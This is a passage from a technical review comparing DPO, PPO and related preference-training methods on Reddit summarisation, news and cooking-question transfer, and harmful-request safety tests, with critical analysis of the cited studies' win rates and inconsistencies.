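With $N = 128$, which Rafailov and colleagues used in their dialogue test, this is 3.9 nats. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) later trained PPO policies on TL;DR that ended 27 to 29 nats from their SFT models. PPO can reach summaries that the SFT model would almost never write, and best-of-N can't show how good those would be.

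### Was the PPO baseline strong?

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a reason for doubt. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

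In theory, DPO shouldn't earn more reward than PPO with the true reward at the same KL. The highest reward at a given KL belongs to $\pi^*$ for some value of $\beta$, and PPO with the true reward is meant to find that policy. If DPO earned more, then PPO stopped short of the optimum, and a reward model can't be the cause because this PPO didn't use one. One of the PPO versions in this test already had normalised rewards and extra hyperparameter tuning. If PPO fell short on a task this simple, it may well have fallen short on TL;DR too.

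The 2020 results loosely support the same conclusion. Before the correction for length, Stiennon and colleagues' largest PPO policy beat the references about 70% of the time, against 57% for the 2023 policy. The judges differ, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the two policies, but it was a good reason to try building a better PPO policy.

DPO may have had room to improve as well. Rafailov and colleagues say that they did not meaningfully tune its $\beta$.

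### Rebuilding PPO

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce the 2020 results with Pythia, a family of open models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size they trained an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO policy, using four random seeds and the same learning rate throughout. Each PPO run generated a million summaries, about 8.6 passes over 116,722 posts. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human references nearly 80% of the time.

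The paper lists more than 20 implementation details, many of them mundane. For example, a model ends its summary with a special token, and many programmers use the same token to pad short texts to a common length. Their code ignores padding when it computes the loss, so it also ignores the end token, and the model never learns to stop. Giving padding its own token fixes this.

The end token matters again during PPO because the reward model learns to score a summary only at that token, so its output for a summary that never ends is meaningless. Huang and colleagues give such summaries a fixed reward of −1. They also start the value network as a copy of the reward model and switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, a token's probability changes between two passes over the same text, so PPO's ratio $\rho_t$ differs from 1 before the policy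 has changed.

PPO can be implemented incorrectly in more ways than DPO. Both can suffer from the padding mistake, but DPO has no value network to initialise and does no sampling during training. A badly implemented PPO policy can still produce readable summaries and a plausible win rate.

Correct implementations of PPO can still differ in optional steps that change the score. One such step, reward whitening, rescales the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it lowered PPO's win rate and shortened its summaries. Policies trained with and without it did about equally well at any given length, so the drop in win rate came largely from the shorter summaries. PPO's advantage over SFT, by contrast, held at every summary length.

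Random seeds mattered most for the smallest model. Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised the learned reward, drifting to KLs of roughly 50 and 85. They earned more reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun to run whole sentences together without spaces.

The reward model was probably part of the problem. On the same preference data, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. If a PPO policy maximises a reward that tends to disagree with GPT-3.5's judgements, it will do badly however good the optimiser is. A comparison between DPO and a single PPO run at this size could have given almost any result.

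Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, mainly to study their implicit rewards, and printed some of their summaries. In one post, a mother wakes the writer by watching television loudly. The writer retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat with heavy bass, and the mother shuts off the internet. The 1-billion-parameter PPO policy's summary attributed the noise that shook the walls to the mother, and the DPO policy's summary said she switched off a song on the television.

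Both summaries are wrong, yet the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored PPO's at 1.33, almost the same as the human reference (1.34), and DPO's at −0.68. This is only one post, but it is a good reason not to use reward-model scores in place of a judge who has read the post.

### PPO, DPO and simpler reinforcement learning

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for training language models. They trained Pythia 6.9B with PPO, simpler reinforcement learning methods and DPO. GPT-4 then judged each policy's summaries of 1,000 test posts against the human references. PPO won 67.6% of comparisons and DPO won 66.6%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

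The simpler methods did better. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, treats the whole summary as one action and makes it more probable if its reward beats a running average. It won 70.7%. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, has the policy write $k$ summaries of each post and compares each one with the rest. The advantage of summary $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

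where $R_i$ is its reward after the KL penalty. If four summaries earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 and the worst has 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. There is no value network. With two summaries per post RLOO won 74.2%, and with four it won 77.9%.

Ahmadian and colleagues' explanation is that PPO's value network and clipping were designed to protect policies that start from random weights, where a few unlucky samples can cause a destructive update. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. The value network's errors also bias the updates. In dialogue training runs, they found that reward fell as PPO relied more on the value network, and that removing clipping did no harm.

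RLOO, which used a reward model and reinforcement learning as PPO did, beat DPO by 11.3 points, more than five standard errors. RLOO was the method the paper advocated, and it took extra compute because it needed four summaries per post at each step. The reported scores also come from the checkpoint with the highest reward on test posts, which may slightly inflate the results of the reinforcement learning methods. These factors seem unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

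Their PPO policy also seems to have been weak. In the same study's dialogue test with a Llama model, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 104.4 for DPO, and its win rate was 30 points lower. Such short replies probably mean that something went wrong in training. Huang and colleagues trained a PPO policy from the same base model and dataset, and it won nearly 80% of comparisons on TL;DR, though with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

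### A comparison with repeated training runs

Gao and colleagues introduced REBEL, which trains a policy to predict the difference in reward between two of its own summaries. Their baselines provide the best-controlled comparison of DPO with PPO on TL;DR among these studies. They trained the DPO and PPO policies from Pythia models of two sizes, using three seeds, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries of 600 test posts with the human references.

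PPO had a higher win rate than DPO at both model sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, PPO's win rate was 51.7%, compared with 42.7% for DPO. At 2.8 billion, it was 67.4%, compared with 53.7%. The standard deviations across seeds were all below 2 percentage points.

They also measured how far each policy had moved from its SFT model. At the smaller size, DPO and PPO had moved almost equally far (a KL of 29.6 and 29.3), but PPO's average reward-model score was much higher, at 1.74 compared with 0.10 for DPO.

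At the larger size, the two policies had nearly the same reward-model score, 2.40 for DPO and 2.37 for PPO. But DPO's KL was 64.3, more than twice PPO's 27.2, and its summaries did much worse when judged by GPT-4.

That large KL also suggests that poor tuning of the DPO baseline may explain some of the 13.7-point gap. A higher $\beta$ might have kept the policy closer to the SFT model and improved its summaries. This is the same concern as the one about PPO in 2023. It is weaker at 1.4 billion parameters, where the KLs match.

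Gao and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, an online version in which the reward model labels fresh pairs. It reached 47.2% at the smaller size, closing half of the gap with PPO, and 63.1% at the larger size, closing about two thirds. Much of PPO's lead therefore did not depend on the PPO algorithm itself.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TL;DR to test new training methods, with DPO and sometimes PPO as baselines. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) compares its method with both. In a low-precision format, PPO's value function fitted badly and the policy could collapse, so the paper uses full 32-bit precision for PPO. It trains DPO in a 16-bit format with a standard library's default settings. The problem with PPO isn't universal, since Huang and colleagues got strong PPO policies with mixed 16-bit precision.

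*GVPO++* (2026) reports a DPO baseline on a newer model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The SFT model wrote the training summaries, an existing reward model scored them, and both DPO and the paper's own method, GVPO, learned from those scores. The same reward model scored DPO's summaries above the human-written ones 68.3% of the time. GVPO did better than DPO on every measure, including ratings by crowd workers. Because this DPO policy learned from a reward model's labels, its results are weak evidence about training directly on human preference pairs.

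### Which results can be compared

All the win rates below are against human-written summaries of TL;DR posts. The results from 2023 and 2024 are dated because both the base models and the judges are small and old.

| Study | Base model | Judge | DPO | PPO | Is DPO against PPO a fair comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | GPT-4 | about 61% | 57% | Yes, but PPO was probably weak |
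| Ahmadian and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-4 | 66.6% | 67.6% | Yes, but PPO was probably weak |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-4 | 42.7% | 51.7% | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | GPT-4 | 53.7% | 67.4% | Yes, but DPO had drifted much further |
| Gao and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-4 for DPO | 68.4% | 77.6% | No, the PPO figure comes from Huang and colleagues |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | no win rate | nearly 80% (best run) | No |
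| *GVPO++* | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Reward model | 68.3% | not tested | No |

The 9-point gap in the fifth row compares results from two different evaluations, so it is weak evidence that the pattern in the two rows above continues. Gao and colleagues trained only the DPO policy at that size and copied PPO's 77.6% from Huang and colleagues, who used a different judge and a different prompt.

Comparing win rates down a column is risky for the same reasons, but the Pythia results suggest that DPO is easier to reproduce than PPO, whose scores depend heavily on who trained the policy. Two groups trained DPO on the 6.9-billion-parameter model and got 66.6% and 68.4%. PPO's results varied much more. Ahmadian and colleagues got 67.6% with that model, and Gao and colleagues got 67.4% with one less than half its size.

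A well-run PPO policy therefore probably beats DPO on unseen Reddit posts, at least for models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had compared the two at equal summary length, because PPO's win rate in Huang and colleagues' experiments rose with the length of its summaries. The 2023 result is better evidence that DPO can match a mediocre PPO policy with very little tuning, which would be reason enough for many developers to use it.

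## From Reddit posts to news articles

News articles from CNN/DailyMail are the usual test of whether a policy trained on Reddit posts can summarise other kinds of text. In a 2023 study, DPO clearly beat PPO on this test. In a larger 2026 study, the two methods did almost equally well on news when all the training data came from Reddit, and DPO was usually ahead when the training data included some news. Both studies probably used weak PPO policies, so we can't tell from them how DPO compares with PPO at its best.

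### Transfer before DPO

Three years before DPO existed, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate news summaries from policies trained only on Reddit posts. The largest PPO policy did much better than the supervised model it started from, and its summaries were nearly as good as the human references.

Labellers tended to favour longer summaries, and the Reddit-trained PPO policy wrote short ones. A fairer comparison is with summaries of similar length from T5, a language model fine-tuned on the news summaries themselves. The PPO policy nearly matched T5 in this comparison, even though its own fine-tuning used Reddit posts.

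The labellers' instructions may help explain why the preferences carried over to news articles. They had to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed a post to someone who could not read the post. That standard is not specific to Reddit, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn something that also applies to news. Supervised training instead teaches a policy to write like the Reddit users who summarised their own posts.

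Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning and best-of-$N$ sampling. They found that PPO generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to new kinds of input but produced less varied text.

The two studies show that learning from Reddit preferences can improve summaries of news articles, but neither trained a policy with DPO. DPO learns from the same preferences, so it could plausibly get the same benefit.

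### DPO against PPO in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues had the DPO and PPO policies from their Reddit experiment summarise news articles without further training. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written references.

| Policy | Win rate on Reddit, temperature 0 | Win rate on news, temperature 0 | Win rate on news, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 61% | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 57% | 26% | 23% |

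Both policies usually lost to the news references. At temperature 0, DPO had a higher win rate on news than PPO, and its win rate fell less between Reddit and news (25 points, compared with 31 for PPO).

DPO's lead grew from 4 points on Reddit to 10 on news. The two leads are easier to compare as log-odds, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as differences in score:

$$\text{Reddit: } \log\frac{0.61}{0.39} - \log\frac{0.57}{0.43} = 0.17 \qquad \text{News: } \log\frac{0.36}{0.64} - \log\frac{0.26}{0.74} = 0.47$$

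On this scale, DPO's lead over PPO nearly tripled from Reddit posts to news articles. If the model holds, DPO would win about 54% of direct comparisons on Reddit and 62% on news.

Rafailov and colleagues called the result "initial evidence" that DPO policies can generalise about as well as PPO policies, even though PPO also trains on Reddit posts without preference labels.

Their caution was sensible, because the PPO policy may have been weak on news as well as on Reddit. It won only 26% of its comparisons with the reference summaries, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policy came close to the references in average rating. The two results are not directly comparable, because the base models, judges and measures differ. Still, it would be surprising if PPO could not do better than 26%.

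The comparison also lacks a news score for the SFT model that both policies started from. Without it, we can't tell whether PPO training improved news summaries less than DPO did, or made them worse. A smaller improvement would suggest that the PPO policy learned less that was useful outside Reddit, while a decline would suggest that training damaged skills the model already had, perhaps by moving it too far from the SFT model.

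DPO's larger lead on news might also be partly due to summary length, if its summaries were longer than PPO's. The news references are longer than the Reddit ones, so slightly longer summaries could cover more of their content.

### A larger comparison in 2026

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the test with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

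Besides DPO, PPO and GRPO, they tested two other methods that need no reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds-ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the supervised loss and needs no reference model.

GPT-5-nano compared each policy's summaries, all sampled at a temperature of 0.7, with the human references. In the 2023 experiment, higher temperatures reduced PPO's performance more than DPO's, so using the same temperature for both may have put PPO at a disadvantage here.

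The researchers also varied the data for supervised fine-tuning, using Reddit summaries, news summaries, or a mixture before preference training on the Reddit pairs. Only the first arrangement tests how well a policy trained entirely on Reddit handles news. In a fourth arrangement, a larger model supplied synthetic news data for both fine-tuning and preference training.

### Small gaps and good scores

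These are the results for Llama when all the fine-tuning data came from Reddit.

| Training | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |

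PPO generalised far better than DPO when judged by the change in win rate from Reddit posts to news articles. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points, while PPO's rose by 15. But on news, the two policies were only 1.6 points apart, with GRPO between them, so someone who wanted news summaries would have almost no reason to prefer one of the three.

The 1.6-point difference is also too small to trust. If the comparisons were independent, a difference that size would be twice its standard error only with about 7,500 news articles. Retraining either policy could easily change its score by as much.

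Most of the difference in gaps therefore comes from the Reddit scores. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO and the other offline methods over-specialise to the domain they train on. DPO did improve on the SFT model more on Reddit (30 points) than on news (22 points). But PPO gained only 24 points on news and GRPO 23, so DPO's much larger gain than theirs on Reddit came with little or no disadvantage on news.

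The base model's results are another reason to doubt that DPO over-specialised. Before any fine-tuning, Llama's win rate was 29 points lower on news than on Reddit. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO together raised it by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so most of the final gap existed before fine-tuning.

A policy can also show a small gap while performing poorly on its training domain. PPO was trained on Reddit preferences and posts, but its win rate on Reddit was 44.30%, down from the SFT model's 59.57%. In a later version of the study, Karouzos and colleagues attribute PPO's shift towards news partly to forgetting caused by unstable training.

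Forgetting could explain why PPO got worse on Reddit, but it doesn't explain a 24-point improvement on news. PPO may have learned to write longer summaries, which would suit the longer news references better than the short Reddit ones. The win rates don't correct for length, so comparing the lengths of the summaries would be an easy way to check.

DPO had the largest gap of the three methods on Llama but the smallest on OLMo. When all of OLMo's data came from Reddit, the gap was −1.0 points for DPO, 6.5 for PPO and 8.3 for GRPO. On news, DPO and PPO each won 41.70% of comparisons and GRPO won 42.80%, not much better than the base model's 39.14%. The three methods were also close on news with Llama.

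### Reddit preferences after training on news

Developers can often find human-written summaries of news articles even if nobody has collected preferences between them. Supervised fine-tuning on those summaries, followed by preference training on Reddit, is therefore a realistic way to build a news summariser. The table below gives the Reddit and news win rates for every arrangement in which Karouzos and colleagues tested DPO, PPO and GRPO.

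| Model | Data for SFT | SFT only (Reddit / news) | DPO (Reddit / news) | PPO (Reddit / news) | GRPO (Reddit / news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | 59.6 / 36.1 | 89.9 / 58.1 | 44.3 / 59.7 | 62.6 / 58.8 |
| Llama | Reddit and news | 61.6 / 57.3 | 87.7 / 68.5 | 62.5 / 58.1 | 67.9 / 60.7 |
| Llama | News | 66.2 / 54.9 | 67.8 / 56.8 | 45.1 / 60.1 | 60.1 / 63.1 |
| Llama | Synthetic news | 95.7 / 83.4 | 95.8 / 78.5 | 71.9 / 61.4 | 87.2 / 80.2 |
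| OLMo | Reddit | 43.1 / 39.0 | 40.7 / 41.7 | 48.2 / 41.7 | 51.1 / 42.8 |
| OLMo | Reddit and news | 41.5 / 40.4 | 87.8 / 66.9 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 72.5 / 55.9 |
| OLMo | News | 39.6 / 38.2 | 91.0 / 60.4 | 46.4 / 43.0 | 68.1 / 52.1 |
| OLMo | Synthetic news | 75.2 / 70.5 | 80.2 / 72.3 | 47.5 / 60.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

On news articles, DPO beat PPO in five of the eight settings, tied in one and lost in two. All five wins came when training included news text. With only Reddit data, DPO tied with PPO on OLMo and lost narrowly on Llama. Against GRPO, DPO won in four settings and lost in four.

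DPO did best after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of Reddit and news. It won 68.5% of news comparisons with Llama and 66.9% with OLMo, the highest news scores for either model without synthetic data. DPO training on Reddit preferences added 11 points to Llama's news win rate and 27 to OLMo's, compared with 1 and 3 points for PPO and 3 and 15 for GRPO.

In the mixed setting, PPO raised Llama's Reddit win rate by less than 1 point, while DPO raised it by 26. Because PPO improved so little on Reddit, its result on news doesn't show that PPO's improvements fail to transfer. To measure how much transfers, we would need a PPO policy that had improved more on Reddit.

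The choice of supervised training often mattered more than the choice of preference method. Llama won 38.3% of news comparisons when trained with DPO without supervised fine-tuning, and 68.5% when it was fine-tuned on the mixture before DPO on the same preference pairs. This 30-point difference supports Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that how developers adapt a model to a new domain matters more than which preference method they choose.

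The order of supervised training also seemed to matter. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% when it trained on news summaries and then Reddit summaries, but only 35.2% in the opposite order. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training on news last erased summarising skills the model had learned from Reddit. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's 54.9% win rate after training on news alone.

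Adding supervised training on Reddit between the news stage and DPO raised the policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.6% on news and from 67.8% to 91.9% on Reddit. The extra stage may have helped by making the reference model more likely to write summaries like those in the preference pairs.

### Signs of failed training runs

Some of these results look more like training problems than effects of the data. With OLMo, DPO won 41% of Reddit comparisons after supervised training on Reddit and 91% after supervised training on news. With Llama, it won 90% after Reddit and 68% after news. There is no obvious reason why training on news summaries would help one model summarise Reddit posts so much and hurt the other so much.

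A simpler explanation is that some DPO runs barely changed the policy. After supervised training on news, DPO changed Llama's two win rates by less than 2 points each. Three measures of variety in its summaries also stayed the same to two decimal places. On OLMo with only Reddit data, DPO changed each win rate by less than 3 points. Low scores from these runs are weak evidence about whether what a model learns from DPO transfers, because these models seem to have learned very little from it.

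The two versions of the study also describe the training differently. In the first, DPO's learning rate is $10^{-6}$ and PPO's KL coefficient is 0.01. In the later version, both are ten times larger, but the main Reddit and news scores are identical to two decimal places. Different settings would almost certainly have changed the scores, so at least one description is probably wrong. This makes it hard to judge whether either method had suitable settings.

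The paper also contains smaller inconsistencies. The first version's text gives the Llama PPO policy trained on synthetic news a Reddit win rate of 31.87%, while the table gives 71.87%. Each figure matches the gap stated beside it. The later version drops the sentence with the lower figure and keeps the table's gap, which suggests that 71.87% is right. PPO's news score is 61.42% either way. The question-answering results list one PPO gap as 7.34 points, but the two scores differ by 4.34.

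PPO's Reddit scores are the biggest problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with repeated training runs, PPO beat DPO on unseen Reddit posts by 9 to 14 points. Here, with Llama and only Reddit data, DPO beat PPO by 46 points. The newer models and judges seem unlikely to explain such a reversal. The PPO policy here also did worse than its own starting point on its training domain, so it represents the method poorly.

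Both comparisons test DPO against PPO policies that may have been badly trained. The strongest evidence that PPO transfers well to news comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who had no DPO policy to compare it with. A more useful experiment would train a PPO policy as strong as Huang and colleagues' and a well-tuned DPO policy from the same SFT model, then compare them on news at equal summary lengths with several random seeds.

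### Synthetic preferences for news

The highest news scores came from pseudo-labelling, which creates preference pairs for the new domain without human comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that served as the teacher, wrote three summaries of each news article. Karouzos and colleagues paired each of these with the human reference and always marked the teacher's summary as the better one.

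Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries raised Llama's news win rate to 83.4%. Preference training on the synthetic pairs then lowered it to 80.2% with GRPO, 78.5% with DPO and 61.4% with PPO. DPO raised OLMo's win rate slightly, from 70.5% to 72.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which needs neither DPO nor a reward model.

These scores partly reflect how the test works. GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's news summaries to the human references in 96.5% of 200 sampled synthetic pairs, and it also judged the trained policies against the same kind of references. A policy could therefore score well by imitating the teacher's style, whether or not a person would prefer its summaries.

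To find out whether the news articles or the teacher's writing caused the improvement, Karouzos and colleagues also made synthetic data from Reddit posts. They trained Llama with DPO on each set:

| Preference data for DPO | Reddit (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences on Reddit | 89.87 | 58.09 |
| Synthetic preferences on Reddit | 90.52 | 62.88 |
| Synthetic preferences on news | 95.79 | 78.50 |

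Replacing the human preferences on Reddit posts with synthetic ones raised the win rate on news by 4.8 points. Using news articles instead of Reddit posts added another 15.6 points. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the right domain.

The Reddit column complicates that conclusion, because the policy trained on synthetic news also did best on Reddit, beating the one trained on synthetic Reddit data by 5.3 points. With supervised training alone, the difference was larger, at 95.7% against 72.4%. If matching the domain were the main advantage, the Reddit data should have worked better there. Something else about the news data, perhaps the length or structure of the teacher's summaries, must have helped in both domains.

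The amount of data doesn't seem to explain it. When Karouzos and colleagues cut the synthetic news set by 90%, DPO's news win rate fell only from 78.5% to 77.1%, and the supervised model, KTO and ORPO all did slightly better on news.

### Less varied summaries

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a policy's summaries of the same article vary, which a win rate can't show because it depends on one summary of each article. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 news prompts from the Llama policies. To measure semantic diversity, they converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracted the average similarity between the vectors from 1, so identical summaries would score 0. They also measured variety in wording, with a correction for length.

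With only Reddit data, the SFT model had a semantic diversity of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for GRPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO. PPO also had the least varied wording. In this setting, only GRPO fits Karouzos and colleagues' claim that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity.

Their claim fits the synthetic data better. On that data, DPO's semantic diversity fell to 0.07, matching the supervised model trained on the teacher's summaries, while PPO kept 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. The researchers suggest that PPO and GRPO avoided adopting the teacher's style because they trained on their own samples and stayed close to the reference model. But PPO also had a much lower win rate than DPO, so it may have learned less from the synthetic pairs.

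Low variety among summaries of the same article can be acceptable, since a good summary should contain much the same facts each time, but it is more worrying when summaries of different articles sound alike. The DPO policy trained on synthetic news summarised articles about food fads, a Greek island and goal-line technology in nearly the same way, starting with "The article discusses". The DPO policy trained on Reddit preferences summarised the same articles in three distinct styles.

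By exact matching, this kind of stock phrasing appeared in about 10% of the summaries from the policy trained on synthetic news and 10.5% of the teacher's. The figure was around 0.2% for the Reddit-trained policy and the human references. A judge who reads one summary at a time has no reason to object to the phrasing, so the policy could repeat it without losing comparisons.

### From engineering questions to cooking questions

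Karouzos and colleagues also tested transfer between two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary. They trained the policies on preferences between answers to engineering questions, then had them answer cooking questions. GPT-5-nano compared each answer with one that Reddit users had preferred. The format stays the same, so mainly the subject changes.

PPO did better than DPO on cooking questions in six of the eight settings, but its average lead was only 1.5 points and came entirely from OLMo. When all the data came from engineering questions, PPO led by 0.6 points on OLMo and trailed by 3.4 on Llama.

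Preference training often made the answers worse. On OLMo, the SFT models won 64% to 67% of cooking comparisons, depending on their training data. DPO lowered the win rate in all four settings, and PPO lowered it in three. PPO scored higher than DPO on this model mostly because it lowered the win rate less, so its lead is weak evidence that PPO learned something more useful from engineering preferences.

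The test also made it hard to distinguish the methods. The Llama base model already won 61.4% of comparisons with Reddit answers to cooking questions. After training on engineering data, the DPO model won 61.5%, the GRPO model 62.0% and the PPO model 58.1%. The Reddit answers can be easy to beat. In one example, someone asks why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey and whether string beans would work instead. The reference answer recommends potatoes and ignores both questions.

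The later version compares GPT-5-nano's judgements with those of human raters on this task, but not on summarisation. For 60 answers in each forum, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual raters 62% to 80% of the time. The raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. GPT-5-nano therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but a different group of raters could easily reverse a difference of one or two points between policies.

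Karouzos and colleagues noticed that policies trained on engineering questions sometimes answered cooking questions like engineers. When asked about the turkey, the DPO policy explained at length how fat drips off a bare pan, makes smoke and can start a fire. GPT-5-nano tended to judge such answers helpful, so the researchers wrote a second prompt that told it to act as a culinary expert and penalise unsuitable technical language.

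Under this prompt, the win rate of the Llama policy trained with DPO on the engineering forum fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The win rate of the SFT model trained on the same forum fell by 3.0 points, only slightly less than DPO's 3.8, so most of the engineering style probably came from supervised training. Karouzos and colleagues report this test only for SFT and DPO. PPO's small lead on cooking questions could grow or disappear if the judge gave more weight to whether an answer sounded like a cook's.

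## Held-out tests of instruction following, safety and dialogue

Researchers have also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on general instructions, harmful requests, coding, mathematics and dialogue. Neither does better on all of them, and most of the differences are small. Several of the larger ones depend on a single dataset or on answer length.

### A model trained on instructions and safety data

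Janiak and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, starting from LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, then trained separate policies from that SFT model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The preference data combined AlpacaFarm with PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which one response was safe and the other unsafe. They trained PPO's reward model on the same data.

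They then tested every policy on seven sets of prompts, which differ in how far they are from the training data.

| Test set | Prompts | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 1,033 | Only the prompts |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Instructions from other sources |
| Sequential Instructions | 533 | Harder instructions built from familiar prompts |
| TL;DR | 1,311 | Nearly a new task |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2,465 | Only the prompts |
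| BeaverTails | 700 | Harmful requests from another collection |
| DataAdvisor | 1,000 | Harmful requests from another collection |

TL;DR is the only held-out test where the task really changes. About 0.7% of the AlpacaFarm training prompts ask for a summary, and most of those are about formal articles, not Reddit posts.

Llama-3.1-70B judged each answer against a reference answer, and a policy succeeded if its answer was at least as good. To check the judge, three annotators rated answers to 160 prompts. They agreed with it 98.4% of the time on whether an answer wrongly accepted a harmful request. Agreement was far lower on factuality and conciseness. On conciseness it was 63.2%, not far above the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. The answers they rated came from four larger or newer models, including the judge itself, so agreement could be different for the 7-billion-parameter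 policies' answers.

### Harmful requests

The safety results are therefore the most reliable. This table shows how often each policy accepted harmful requests at a temperature of 0.1. Best-of-16 means that PPO's reward model chose among 16 answers from the SFT model.

| Policy | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | BeaverTails (%) | DataAdvisor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
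| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |

DPO and PPO both generalised well. On new prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training data, DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO all accepted fewer than 8% of harmful requests, and KTO looked slightly safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor, a different dataset, KTO and ORPO accepted more than a third of harmful requests, while DPO and PPO accepted almost none.

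Whether DPO or PPO accepted fewer requests depends on the test set. DPO accepted about 88 of the 700 BeaverTails requests and PPO accepted 126. On DataAdvisor, DPO accepted 26 of 1,000 and PPO accepted 4. If the answers are treated as independent, these differences are about 2.8 and 4.1 standard errors, so the choice of test requests is unlikely to explain either one. Training the policies again might still change the results, and Janiak and colleagues' uncertainty estimates don't cover that variation because they come from resampling prompts.

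DPO's lead on BeaverTails looks more robust than PPO's lead on DataAdvisor. At a temperature of 1, DPO accepted 11.0% of BeaverTails requests and PPO accepted 17.9%. On DataAdvisor, DPO accepted 2.4% and PPO accepted 2.0%, a difference of four requests.

Neither policy achieved its low acceptance rate by refusing everything. At the lower temperature, both wrongly refused fewer than 3% of ordinary prompts. At a temperature of 1, PPO refused 5.2% of AlpacaEval instructions and DPO refused 2.2%. When tuning PPO, the researchers found that false refusals rose steeply once the policy's KL divergence went above 6, so they set the KL penalty to keep it below that.

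The judge also checked whether a policy that refused a request explained the danger or suggested something safer. On DataAdvisor, DPO matched the reference answers on this measure 56% of the time and PPO 22%. A developer who wants helpful refusals might therefore prefer DPO, even though this is the test set where PPO accepted fewer harmful requests.

With the same reward model, best-of-16 still accepted 88.1% of DataAdvisor requests. At such a low temperature, the 16 answers are often nearly identical, which leaves little to choose from, but even at a temperature of 1 the rate was 73.9%. PPO must have made refusals much more likely than they were under the SFT model, and this carried over to requests from a new source.

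DPO's strong result did not carry over to another base model. Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2, though without PPO. At a temperature of 1, the DPO policy accepted 42% of the harmful requests in each of BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. KTO, which had done much worse than DPO on LLaMA, accepted 17% in BeaverTails and 16% in DataAdvisor.

How developers run DPO also affects how well it generalises. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes DPO's safety training as brittle on unfamiliar data. Its method arranges the preference pairs by difficulty and updates the reference model during training. This reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar data by an average of 13.6 percentage points across three model families and three seeds, more than twice the gap between DPO and PPO on BeaverTails.

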